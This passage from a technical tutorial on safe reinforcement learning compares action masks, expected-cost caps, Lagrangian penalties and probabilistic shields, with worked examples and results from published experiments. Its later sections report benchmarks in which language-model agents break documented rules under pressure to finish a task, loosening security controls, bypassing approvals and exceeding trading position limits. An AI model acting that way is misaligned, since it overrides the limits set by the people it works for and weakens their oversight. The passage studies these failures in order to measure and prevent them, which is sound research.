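and no term in this sum is negative. The sum can be at most 0 only if every term is 0, so $x(s,a)=0$ wherever $c(s,a)>0$. But $x(s,a)$ is 0 only if the agent has no chance of ever taking action $a$ in state $s$. The policies that meet the cap are therefore exactly those that, with probability one, never do anything that costs something. Conversely, any such policy has an expected cost of 0.

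Like a shield with a risk threshold of zero, the corresponding mask must also remove actions that could make a later cost unavoidable. The remaining problem is an ordinary MDP, so the agent no longer needs to randomise.

The equivalence holds only under two conditions. First, costs must not be negative. In Szepesvári's example, the budget is 0, but the agent may still cross in a third of its starts on the left because negative costs on the right offset the cost of crossing. Second, the agent must stay in states that the policy can reach from its expected starts, because the cap constrains only those states. If a visitor carries the hospital robot into a room that was unreachable under its model, the solution to the CMDP may prescribe any action there, including one that incurs a cost, whereas a mask defined for every state still applies.

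### The seven outcomes with a budget of 0.1

Give the agent in the running example a budget of 0.1, again without discounting. Only the forbidden choice costs anything, and it costs 1, so the agent can take it with probability at most 0.1. If the best of the seven outcomes lies behind "forbidden", the agent takes that choice with probability 0.1 and otherwise goes to the best of the remaining three outcomes. If the best outcome lies elsewhere, it never takes the forbidden choice. An observer who does not know the goal should expect it with probability

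$$\tfrac{4}{7}\times 0.1\approx 0.057.$$

This 5.7% is an average over robots with different goals. For four in every seven goals, the robot enters the storeroom about 100 times in 1,000 nights, and for the other three it never enters. A robot that benefits from entering uses its full allowance whether the best ward behind the door is worth 0.01 more to it than the best one in the public corridor or 0.5 more. A cap of 0.1 on the cost of each run would keep every robot out, as the mask does, because a single entry costs 1.

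### Setting the cost, the horizon and the budget

The designer must decide which states and actions incur a cost. As with masks, it is safer to assign a cost to being in the storeroom than to using its door. Different harms are better kept under separate caps. If scraped paint and injured patients share one budget, the agent can make room for injuries by scraping less paint. Credits for good behaviour also let it offset harm. Costs that the agent cannot avoid should stay out of the total, since they use up the budget without influencing its behaviour.

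The horizon is easier to get wrong. Suppose the hospital accepts one scrape a day, a day has 1,000 steps, and the designer sets $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=1$. With that discount rate, the total weight of all steps in a run is only about 100, so the budget should be 0.1, and the robot has ten times the intended allowance. Late scrapes also add very little to the discounted cost. A robot that is careful for 500 steps and then scrapes something at every step forever has a discounted cost of about 0.66, which is within the budget. If a scrape in the evening is as bad as one in the morning, the designer should add up undiscounted costs over a fixed period or cap the long-run average per step. The length of a fixed period matters too, because a budget of 1 per eight-hour shift allows three times as much as a budget of 1 per day.

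How often the agent may make the forbidden choice depends only on the ratio of the budget to the cost. A cost of 1 with a budget of 0.1 and a cost of 10 with a budget of 1 both allow it in one run in ten. The designer can choose a budget by deciding how often the worst event the cap covers may happen. If it may happen once in 10,000 runs, a cost of 1 needs a budget of 0.0001. If it must never happen, the designer should set the budget to zero or use a mask, because under any positive budget a high cost makes the event rarer without ruling it out. No policy can satisfy a budget below the lowest achievable cost, and a budget above what the agent would incur anyway has no effect.

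## Turning the cap into a penalty: Lagrangian relaxation and where it falls short

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and one unknown for every pair of state and action, so it can't be used for a robot that learns from camera images. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can handle such problems, but they maximise a single reward. Lagrangian relaxation makes them usable by replacing the cap with a penalty, subtracted from the reward, for each unit of cost.

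### From a cap to a price

Write $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total task reward and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian combines them:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy, chooses the multiplier $\lambda$, and wants $L$ to be as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can push $L$ down without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy stays within the budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$, which leaves $L=J_r(\pi)$. The capped problem is therefore the same as

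$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge 0}L(\pi,\lambda).$$

The problem becomes simpler if we reverse the order and choose $\lambda$ first. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so the agent only has to maximise $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$. This is its value under the reward $r-\lambda c$, which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) call the penalised reward in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. The result is an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions but no cap.

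The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of constraint violation. More exactly, $\lambda$ is the penalty on every unit of cost, including the units that the budget allows. The term $\lambda d$ adds a constant to the agent's objective, which doesn't affect its behaviour.

### Why the order can be reversed

For any $\lambda$, a policy that meets the cap has $L(\pi,\lambda)\ge J_r(\pi)$, so the highest value of $L$ over all policies is at least the best reward possible under the cap. Each $\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound on that reward, and the reversed problem is to find the lowest bound. Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals the best reward possible under the cap.

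A finite CMDP has this property because it is a linear program in the visit distribution. Any linear program with a finite optimum has a dual program with the same optimal value, and $\lambda$ is the dual variable for the cost cap. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to a problem with a bonus for random behaviour. The bonus makes the objective concave instead of linear, and the proof also requires that some policy stay strictly within the budget.

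A policy with some room to spare also limits how large the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ can be. If a policy $\pi_s$ stays $\sigma$ below the budget, and $V(d)$ is the best reward possible with budget $d$, then

$$V(d)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda^*)\ge J_r(\pi_s)+\lambda^*\sigma,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda^*\le\frac{V(d)-J_r(\pi_s)}{\sigma}.$$

When even the most careful policy only just meets the budget, this bound is very weak, and training may need a very large price.

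### The multiplier is the marginal value of budget

Strong duality also explains what $\lambda^*$ measures. It gives

$$V(d)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big[\max_\pi\big(J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)\big)+\lambda d\Big].$$

Because the inner maximum does not depend on $d$, a small increase $\varepsilon$ in the budget raises the best reward by $\lambda^*\varepsilon$, so $\lambda^*$ is the slope of $V$.

In the two-state example, where the agent may cross from left to right in a third of its starts on the left, each extra 0.1 of budget allows crossings in another 10% of runs, and each crossing earns 1. Hence $V(d)=0.5+d$ until the agent always crosses, and $\lambda^*=1$. In the seven-outcome example, let $f$ be the value of the best outcome behind "forbidden" and $b$ the value of the best one elsewhere. If $f$ is larger, a budget $d$ between 0 and 1 gives

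$$V(d)=b+d\,(f-b),$$

so the price is the gap $f-b$. If $f$ is smaller, the price is 0. Over all goals, the best of seven outcomes averages 7/8 and the best of the three unforbidden ones averages 3/4, so the average price is 1/8.

At a budget of exactly zero, every $\lambda \ge f-b$ is optimal. The slope there is one-sided because no policy in this example can have a negative cost.

In large problems nobody knows $V$, but training with many values of the penalty weight $\lambda$ can trace it roughly. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) does this with 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated robot tasks. The slope of reward against cost differed between tasks and also between cost limits on the same task. A $\lambda$ tuned for one limit is therefore a poor guide to the right value for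 another, even on the same task.

### Learning the price during training

Primal-dual training adjusts the policy (the primal variable) and the price (the dual variable) together. One round has four steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records task reward and cost.
2. The program changes the policy a little so that it earns more of the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$.
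3. It estimates the policy's expected cost from the recorded runs.
4. It updates the price to $\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

If the budget is 0.1, the estimated cost is 0.3 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.1. When the estimated cost is below the budget, the multiplier falls, but never below zero.

Tessler and colleagues published a method in 2018 that follows this pattern. It also trains a critic, a network that predicts future penalised reward, and uses its predictions to improve the policy. The critic updates fastest, then the policy, then the penalty weight. They tested the method on six simulated robots with a 25% cap on average torque, meant to protect the motors. The table gives average torque and then reward for four of them.

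| Robot | No penalty | λ fixed at 0.1 | λ fixed at 100 | Learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |

The learned penalty weight brought all four robots within two percentage points of the cap, which no single fixed penalty weight did. But Walker2d met the cap without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward as it did with the learned one. Its penalty weight should have fallen to zero, so either that weight or the policy had not converged to the solution the theory predicts.

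Current software uses the same update rule. For example, the open-source library OmniSafe implements step 4 as written. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large initial $\lambda$ or step size can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations. It is also common to bound $\lambda$, because letting it keep growing while the agent is still incompetent can destabilise learning. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) rescales the objective so that its overall size stays bounded as $\lambda$ grows.

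A more persistent difficulty is that the price lags behind the cost. It keeps rising for as long as the cost exceeds the budget, so it is highest just when the cost returns to the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, the price falls for a long time, and the violations return. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) addresses this with a PID controller, the usual remedy in control engineering. The controller sets the price from the current excess, the accumulated excess and the recent change in cost, so the price can react before the accumulated excess has built up. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses such a controller for cars.

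PID control adds settings that the designer has to tune. In one driving task in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the violation rate ranged from 51% to 99.8% depending on the weight given to the recent change in cost. Neither PID nor the plain update was consistently better over 2,480 training runs. In one of Spoor and colleagues' navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, the plain update's average cost was 9.1 and PID's was 27.5. In another, with a limit of 25, both stayed within the limit and PID earned more reward.

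*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the penalty weight can also jump between extremes. If the policy is held fixed, the exact solution for the weight is 0 whenever cost is below the budget and its upper limit whenever cost is above it. The paper replaces this jump with a smooth response that can start penalizing cost before the average reaches the budget. In 6 of 18 settings in a benchmark of video-game-like tasks, the resulting agent earned more than the human baseline on average while staying within the cost budget. However, smoothing changes the problem, and the proof that the method finds the true capped optimum requires a smoothing setting calculated from the optimal penalty weight, which is unknown at the start.

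### Why the right price is not enough

The cap is still needed after training has found $\lambda^*$. Spoor and colleagues write, citing earlier work, that solving the penalised problem at $\lambda^*$ is equivalent to solving the constrained one. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls this argument seriously flawed, and the two-state example shows why. At $\lambda=1$, crossing from the left earns a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of 1, while staying on the left earns 0 and incurs no penalty. The penalised agent is indifferent between them, so every policy is optimal. That includes the capped optimum, but also always crossing, which exceeds the budget, and never crossing, which earns half as much as the capped optimum. The agent always crosses if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never crosses if it is above 1.

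The same happens in the seven-outcome example with a budget of 0.1. The agent compares $f-\lambda$ with $b$, so it always takes the forbidden choice if the gap $f-b$ exceeds $\lambda$ and never takes it if the gap is smaller. No fixed $\lambda$ makes taking the forbidden choice with 10% probability the agent's only optimal policy.

Strong duality equates the optimal values of the capped problem and its dual, but it doesn't guarantee that every policy maximising the penalised reward solves the capped problem. A policy that is optimal under the cap maximises the penalised reward at $\lambda^*$, but so may policies that break the cap or leave some of the budget unused. If the only optimal policy under the cap is randomised, another policy must tie with it at $\lambda^*$, because the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

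A fixed penalty also makes a robot's behavior depend on how much it gains by entering. Under the cap, it enters one night in ten however little it gains. With a fixed penalty of 0.2, a robot that gains 0.01 never enters and one that gains 0.5 enters every night. A designer who doesn't know how much the robot stands to gain therefore can't choose a penalty that lets it enter only occasionally, though a penalty above the largest possible gain would keep it out.

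### No single reward will do

The failure extends beyond badly chosen values of $\lambda$. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study goals that are convex functions of the visit distribution, a class that includes constrained MDPs. They prove that for some of these goals, no stationary reward (a fixed function of state and action) has exactly the same optimal policies as the goal. This is because every stationary reward has a deterministic optimal policy, while for some goals, such as spreading visits as evenly as possible, only random policies are optimal. The same argument applies to caps whose optimal policies are all random, such as the budget of 0.1, but not to caps with a deterministic optimal policy.

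A theorem about preferences by Bowling and colleagues, restated in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), leads to the same conclusion. A reward on states and actions can represent preferences over policies only if those preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are the standard conditions for maximising expected utility, and a fifth axiom about delay. One of the four, independence, requires that anyone who prefers $A$ to $B$ also prefers $A$ to a lottery between $A$ and $B$. Preferences under the cap violate this axiom. Let $A$ be "never enter the storeroom" and $B$ "always enter", with a budget of 0.1 and a better ward behind the door. $A$ is preferable to $B$, because $B$ violates the cap. But a lottery that picks $B$ with probability 0.1 is preferable to $A$, because it stays within the budget and sometimes reaches the better ward.

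Zahavy and colleagues fix this by letting the reward change. They set up a game between a policy player and a cost player. In each round, the cost player sets the reward in response to the policies so far, and the policy player looks for a policy that does well under it. The solution is the average of all the policies' visit distributions. If both players use learning methods whose average regret (the shortfall from the best fixed choice in hindsight) shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds, this average approaches the optimum at the same rate.

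The seven-outcome example shows why averaging works. Suppose the gap is 0.2, the budget is 0.1, and the cost player uses the usual price update with a step size of 0.1. The price then rises by 0.09 in each round the policy enters the storeroom and falls by 0.01 in each round it stays out. Because the policy enters whenever the price is below 0.2, the price stays near 0.2, which in the long run requires nine rounds of staying out for each round of entering. The average policy therefore enters 10% of the time, as the cap requires, although each individual policy either always enters or never does.

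Lu and colleagues object that deploying an average policy is impractical, because the designer has to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each use. The guarantee then covers only the average over these picks, and any one of them may violate the constraint badly. Designers usually deploy the final policy instead, which in the calculation above would be "always" or "never", depending on when training stopped. Lu and colleagues found this kind of oscillation in a problem with two actions, where the correct policy takes the first action 30% of the time. An established primal-dual method was still oscillating after 1,000 rounds.

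Szepesvári argues that the usual choice of speeds makes this worse. If the policy is updated much faster than the price, as in Tessler and colleagues' method, it becomes nearly optimal for each price and so keeps swinging between extremes. In a simulation with one state and two actions, only the slower variable settled. The policy converged when the price was updated faster, though slowly and with oscillations. Tessler and colleagues prove that their method converges to a policy that meets the cap, but such proofs usually assume that the best policy changes smoothly with the price. That assumption fails at a tie, where the best policy jumps.

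Another remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for random behaviour, which Lu and colleagues use to obtain a guarantee for the final policy. With the bonus, each price has exactly one optimal policy, and that policy changes smoothly as the price changes. Treat the seven-outcome example as a choice between the best outcome behind the door and the best one elsewhere, and give the bonus a weight $\tau$. The probability $x$ of entering then satisfies

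$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{f-b-\lambda}{\tau}\Big).$$

With a gap of 0.2 and $\tau=0.01$, a fixed penalty of 0.222 makes the robot enter the required 10% of the time. So a fixed penalty can reproduce the cap if the objective also rewards randomness, but it has to be set extremely precisely. The robot enters 0.7% of the time at a penalty of 0.25, half the time at 0.2, and more than 99% of the time at 0.15.

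The price can also keep changing after training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) includes the multiplier in the agent's state and keeps updating it while the agent operates. In the storeroom example, the robot would then enter on about one night in ten, at times that depend on its record. This method needs neither a store of old policies nor a coin toss, but the deployed penalty is no longer fixed.

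### When a fixed penalty equals a mask

If costs are never negative, a budget of zero avoids these difficulties because a deterministic policy is then optimal. The remaining question is how large the penalty has to be.

Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, each forbidden action costs 1, and every state offers at least one free action. Then any

$$\lambda>\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

makes every optimal policy under the penalised reward obey the mask. To prove it, suppose the agent takes a forbidden action in some state. Even if it earns the maximum reward of 1 at this step and at every later one, its penalised total from that state is at most

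$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\lambda<0.$$

The agent would earn at least 0 by taking only free actions from that state onwards, so the forbidden action is never optimal. Since the agent never incurs the penalty, it maximises task reward among the policies that the mask permits, just as a masked agent does.

At $\gamma=0.99$ the penalty must exceed 100. No smaller bound works in general, because the forbidden action might lead to a reward of 1 at every step while the free actions lead to a reward of 0. In the seven-outcome example, where the agent gets a single undiscounted payoff of at most 1, any penalty above 1 is enough.

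The proof applies to every state, so an exactly optimal penalised policy avoids forbidden actions even in states the agent doesn't expect to reach. A zero-budget cap doesn't constrain what the agent does in those states.

The assumption about free actions fails if a harmless-looking step makes a later violation unavoidable. If the violation comes $H$ steps later, discounting shrinks the penalty by $\gamma^H$, and $\lambda$ must exceed $1/\big((1-\gamma)\gamma^H\big)$. For a delay of 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$, this threshold is 273. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) proves a similar result for deterministic environments in which an unsafe state is permanent and yields $-C$ at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and at most $H$ steps to the violation, the condition is $C>1/\gamma^{H}-1$, or 1.73 in the same case. This threshold is lower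 because the agent incurs the penalty at every step and also loses all later task reward.

The required penalty rises much more when an action leads to a forbidden state only by chance. Suppose the designer penalises being in the storeroom, and a shortcut over the polished ramp accidentally leads there once in 1,000 attempts. A zero budget rules the shortcut out. A penalised agent weighs an expected penalty of about $\lambda/1000$ against a gain of up to 100, so ruling out the shortcut can take a penalty of about 100,000. A penalty of 101 is enough only if the designer applies it to taking the shortcut itself.

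If rewards have no upper limit, no finite penalty works for every task, because a large enough reward will outweigh it. The penalty can also be too small if the designer underestimates the limit. Thomas and colleagues' software estimates the highest reward from the data so far and recalculates the penalty during training, so an unexpectedly high reward can make the current penalty too small. A mask avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on rewards. The bound also fails without discounting in a task that never ends, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

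Imperfect learning is the more common problem, because the proof applies only to an exactly optimal policy. An agent that learns by trial and error must take forbidden actions to discover their penalties, and it may still misjudge those penalties in states it has seldom visited. Thomas and colleagues reduce the need for real violations by training the agent on predictions from a learned model. Their guarantee relies on planning for the worst outcome the model considers possible, and it holds only if the true outcome is always among those considered. Their software averages over several models instead, because planning for the worst case made the agent too cautious in practice.

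Setting the penalty very high as a precaution can interfere with training. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a large initial $\lambda$ can slow learning. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, a fixed penalty of 100 cut the Humanoid's reward from 617 to 119 and left its torque at 30.5%, higher than without any penalty. The optimal policy under that penalty can't use more torque than the unpenalised optimum, so the training must have failed. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest tested penalty that kept reward above 75% of the unpenalised level was between 1 and 30, depending on the task. Scales of reward and cost differ between tasks, so these values can't be compared directly with the bound of 100, but they leave little room for a generous safety margin. To avoid guesswork, *ROSARL* (2023) estimates the necessary penalty during learning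 and applies it whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state.

Finally, the entropy bonus that lets a fixed penalty reproduce a 10% cap also prevents the penalty from reproducing a mask exactly. The bonus keeps the probability of every available action above zero under any finite penalty. In the storeroom example with $\tau=0.1$, a gap of 0.2 and a penalty of 1, the robot would still enter about once in 3,000 nights, whereas a mask would keep it out entirely.

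## Checking whether trained agents keep the constraint

The guarantees so far assume an optimal policy or a correct model, so a designer also has to test trained agents. The experiments below measured compliance, meaning how often agents did what the constraint forbids, but none measured whether the agents had an incentive to gain power. Compliance doesn't rule out that incentive. In the seven-outcome example, an agent with a mask on "forbidden" complies perfectly, yet for two goals in three it still picks "ordinary", the choice that keeps more outcomes open. To measure the incentive, an experimenter would have to train agents on many different task rewards in one environment, with and without the constraint, and compare how often they move to states with more power.

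### Masks against penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón (2020) made an early comparison of masking with penalties. Their agent plays μRTS, a small real-time strategy game, and earns 1 for each resource it harvests and 1 for each it brings back to base. Every command must name a unit, and usually only two squares on the map hold a unit the agent can command, so a randomly chosen square is valid with probability 0.125 on a 4×4 map and 0.0034 on a 24×24 map. Some agents trained with a mask on the choice of unit and of attack target. Others trained without a mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid command. Each setting had four training runs of 500,000 steps.

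| Map | Reward, best penalty | Reward, mask | Reward, mask removed after training | Commands to an invalid unit per game after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the three larger maps, most agents with a penalty above zero gave almost no invalid commands, but they also harvested almost nothing. A tester who counted only violations would have passed them. Even on the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 1 earned no reward.

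Huang and Ontañón stress that the masked agents still performed fairly well after losing the mask, but the last column matters more for safety. Since a game lasts at most 200 steps, it shows that on the larger maps these agents sent most of their commands to invalid units. Training never changes a masked score, so the policy hasn't learned the rule and the mask has to stay on.

The game's big limitation as a safety test is that invalid commands have no effect, so no agent could gain by giving them. The experiment shows that masks speed up learning when useless actions are common, but not how well any constraint works when an agent could gain by breaking it.

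### A shield with a guarantee during training

Breaking the constraint does pay in some of the environments that Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used. The designer labels some states unsafe and sets a limit $p$ on the probability of ever reaching one. The method then enlarges the MDP, much like the 2026 robust shield by the same first author. It has four steps:

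1. For every state $s$, calculate $\beta(s)$, an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from there. An unsafe state has $\beta=1$. The usual iterative calculation approaches the true value from below and could understate the danger, so the program uses a variant that also bounds it from above.
2. Add a safety level $q$ to each state, which is the probability of failure the agent may still incur. It starts at $p$.
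3. At each step, let the agent choose a probability $x(a)$ for each ordinary action and a safety level $\alpha(s')$ for each possible next state, subject to

$$\alpha(s')\ge\beta(s'),\qquad \sum_a x(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\le q.$$

4. Train a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in the enlarged MDP.

The first condition stops the agent from choosing a level that no policy could achieve. The second keeps the average next level at or below the current one. The average level therefore never rises above $p$, and since every unsafe state has level 1, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most $p$. This argument doesn't require a good policy, so it covers the nearly random behaviour at the start of training as well as the final policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy in the enlarged MDP gets as much reward as any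 policy that respects the limit.

In the seven-outcome example, with the storeroom as the unsafe state and $p=0.1$, the level must be 1 behind the door and can be 0 everywhere else. The second condition is therefore $x\cdot 1+(1-x)\cdot 0\le 0.1$, where $x$ is the probability of entering. The shielded robot may enter one night in ten, the same limit as under an expected-cost cap of 0.1. In the paper, training without constraint violations means that no policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds $p$, so a single run can still end in one unless $p$ is zero.

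The experiments compared the shield with three alternatives, usually across 10 training runs: PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint; PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier; and CPO, which builds the limit into each policy update. The limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In two of the grid worlds, the direct route to the goal runs into lava. PPO took the direct route immediately. The shielded agent learned more slowly to use a bridge or a detour, and ended with almost the full reward. In a Pac-Man game, the shield handled more than 100,000 states, even with the coins left out of its model. The shield kept the agent within the limit throughout training in every environment. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward across the environments.

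The comparison favours the shield, which was given the transition probabilities that matter for safety, while the other methods had to learn from experience. Training was also short, at 25,000 steps (about 12 batches) in two of the environments. This left little time for PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier to fall from its starting value of 10, which was used even in grid worlds where the total reward is at most 1.

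Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tried again with $p=0.5$, longer training and three runs per method. CPO reached the optimal policy in two environments while staying roughly within the limit, but it took much longer than the shield. PPO-Lagrangian converged in neither of those two, and neither method converged within a million steps in the other environments they retested. A designer who has a correct safety model should use it, but it is less clear how a carefully tuned learned cap would have done.

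### A learned shield against a learned cap

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use the full model. Its agent drives through a simulated city by choosing among four manoeuvres, each of which takes it to the next junction in one direction. Half of the episodes take place at school time, when pedestrians stand on the shortest route. A network learns from experience how likely each manoeuvre is to finish safely. The program multiplies the agent's probability of choosing a manoeuvre by this estimate and rescales the results. This makes dangerous manoeuvres rare but rules them out only when the estimate is exactly zero. The rules for judging single steps are correct and the sensors have no noise.

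Each method had 10 training runs of 500,000 steps. On the larger map, a shield that learned its estimates during training had 83% fewer violations than a Lagrangian agent with the same manoeuvres. A shield that learned them beforehand had almost none, although gathering its data could be dangerous in the real world. On a smaller map, where the car repeats its previous move with probability 0.3 whatever the agent chooses, the two shields had 80% and 99% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent, respectively. A shield that looked only one step ahead had about four times as many violations there as the one that learned during training.

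The table gives task reward and total violations from the search for good Lagrangian settings on the larger map, averaged over three runs.

| Cost limit | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.02 | Step size 0.05 | Step size 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607, 817 | 0.405, 638 | 0.203, 370 | 0.000, 206 |
| 0.05 | 0.608, 828 | 0.602, 773 | 0.094, 339 | 0.000, 211 |
| 0.15 | 0.609, 864 | 0.408, 593 | 0.101, 329 | 0.000, 270 |
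| 0.3 | 0.610, 835 | 0.606, 832 | 0.402, 481 | 0.164, 350 |

The multiplier's step size affected the results far more than the limit the designer set. With a small step size, agents solved the task but committed over 800 violations, whether the limit was 0 or 0.3. With a large step size, they committed fewer violations but earned little or no reward. The averages also hide differences between runs. In the first row, 0.405 and 0.203 are two thirds and one third of 0.607, and the reported standard errors are consistent with each run either solving the task or earning nothing. Fixed penalties did no better on this map, where all six that Ascari and colleagues tried gave zero reward and between 139 and 147 violations.

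These totals cover the whole of training, so they don't show whether the final policies complied. Spoor and colleagues report costs over the last 5% of training for their eight robot tasks, each with two cost limits. The average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 settings with the plain multiplier update, in 7 with the PID update and in 7 with a fixed multiplier chosen for that limit. With the plain update, it never exceeded the limit by more than 11%.

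### Language-model agents under pressure to finish

Language-model agents often receive their limits as text. A written rule differs from a mask because the tools will still carry out the forbidden action, and from a CMDP cap because nothing computes a cost and holds its average down. Without added pressure, agents often follow such limits. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), 85% of the outputs from 22 agent configurations stayed within a stated spending cap.

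*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how pressure to finish a task affects rule-breaking. It gave 12 open models office tasks in which the agent could reach the goal only by breaking a rule, such as by paying an invoice that lacks a second signature. In one version the user stated the rule in the instructions, and in another it appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. In half of these runs, the instructions also told the agent to continue until the task was complete, and an automated message sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. A program scored each run by checking whether the protected item had changed.

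| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Ignorance of the rules explains very few of these violations. With persistence, 98.3% of the violations of documented rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, and in 87 of 98 such runs that a language model reviewed, the agent had written the rule down before it acted. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the documented rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. Low violation rates need checking too, since gpt-oss-20b avoided some violations only because it often failed to use the work tools.

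Of the 97 scenarios, 27 involve loosening a security control or bypassing a restriction such as an approval. These actions come closer to power-seeking than anything else in this section. Persistence raised violations of documented rules more in these two categories than in the others. But the agents were finishing an assigned task, and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents with many other goals would do the same.

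Numeric limits have the same weakness. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models in simulated economic jobs. When a user asked for a trade above the position limit, no model made one. When the models had only a return target, two exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their trades, and two others did so in over 30%. The target may not explain the whole gap, because a request to break a limit also draws attention to the limit. Still, a test of only improper requests would have missed the problem.

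### What to log

Evaluators should count violations during training separately from those after it, and report each count alongside the task reward. If an agent breaks the constraint often at first and never later, it learned the rule by breaking it, which is fine in a simulator but perhaps not on a real machine. An agent with a learned action mask can show this pattern. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations were somewhat higher at first and then fell to nearly zero. If violations and reward are both low, the agent may be doing very little. If violations continue at a steady rate while reward is good, the designer should compare that rate with the budget, since the budget may allow it.

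The worst result matters both among training runs and among episodes of a single policy. One run that does much worse than the rest indicates that training is unstable, so the designer should test the exact policy that will be deployed instead of relying on the method's average. In one of Spoor and colleagues' tasks with a limit of 25, PID training had an average cost of 16.8 over 10 runs, with a standard deviation of 28.3. Costs can't be negative there, so a spread that large is possible only if at least one run exceeded the limit. If a single policy has an acceptable average cost but a few episodes with very high costs, that indicates that the constraint itself is too weak, and more training won't help. A tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a violation to show with 95% confidence that violations occur in no more than one episode in 1,000.

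How often a mask or shield intervenes indicates how much the system's safety depends on it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the shield prevented every violation at the end of training, but the policy underneath was still unsafe, so the agent would have looked safe from a log of violations alone. If the mask removes actions before the agent chooses, there are no interventions to count, so the program should instead record the probability the policy would give to forbidden actions without the mask.

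A high figure can mean that the forbidden actions increase reward or just that the policy never learned about them. To find out which, the designer can remove the mask in a simulator and let training continue. If the agent stops taking the forbidden actions, they were useless, as in μRTS. If it takes them more often and its reward rises, the mask was blocking actions that benefit the agent.

For a learned cap, plotting $\lambda$ over training alongside the cost is useful. The interpretations below follow from the theory of the multiplier.

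| Path of λ | Cost | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0 and stays there | Below the budget | The cap has no effect on this agent |
| Settles above 0 | At the budget | The cap is binding |
| Stays well above 0 | Far below the budget | The price is coming down too slowly, and the agent is too cautious |
| Keeps rising | Above the budget | No policy meets the budget, or training hasn't found one |
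| Swings up and down | Swings around the budget | The policy is jumping between extremes, so the final one depends on when training stops |

The second pattern is the one most designers hope for. It also means that the agent would earn more under a looser cap.

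## Testing a masked agent against the power-seeking theorems

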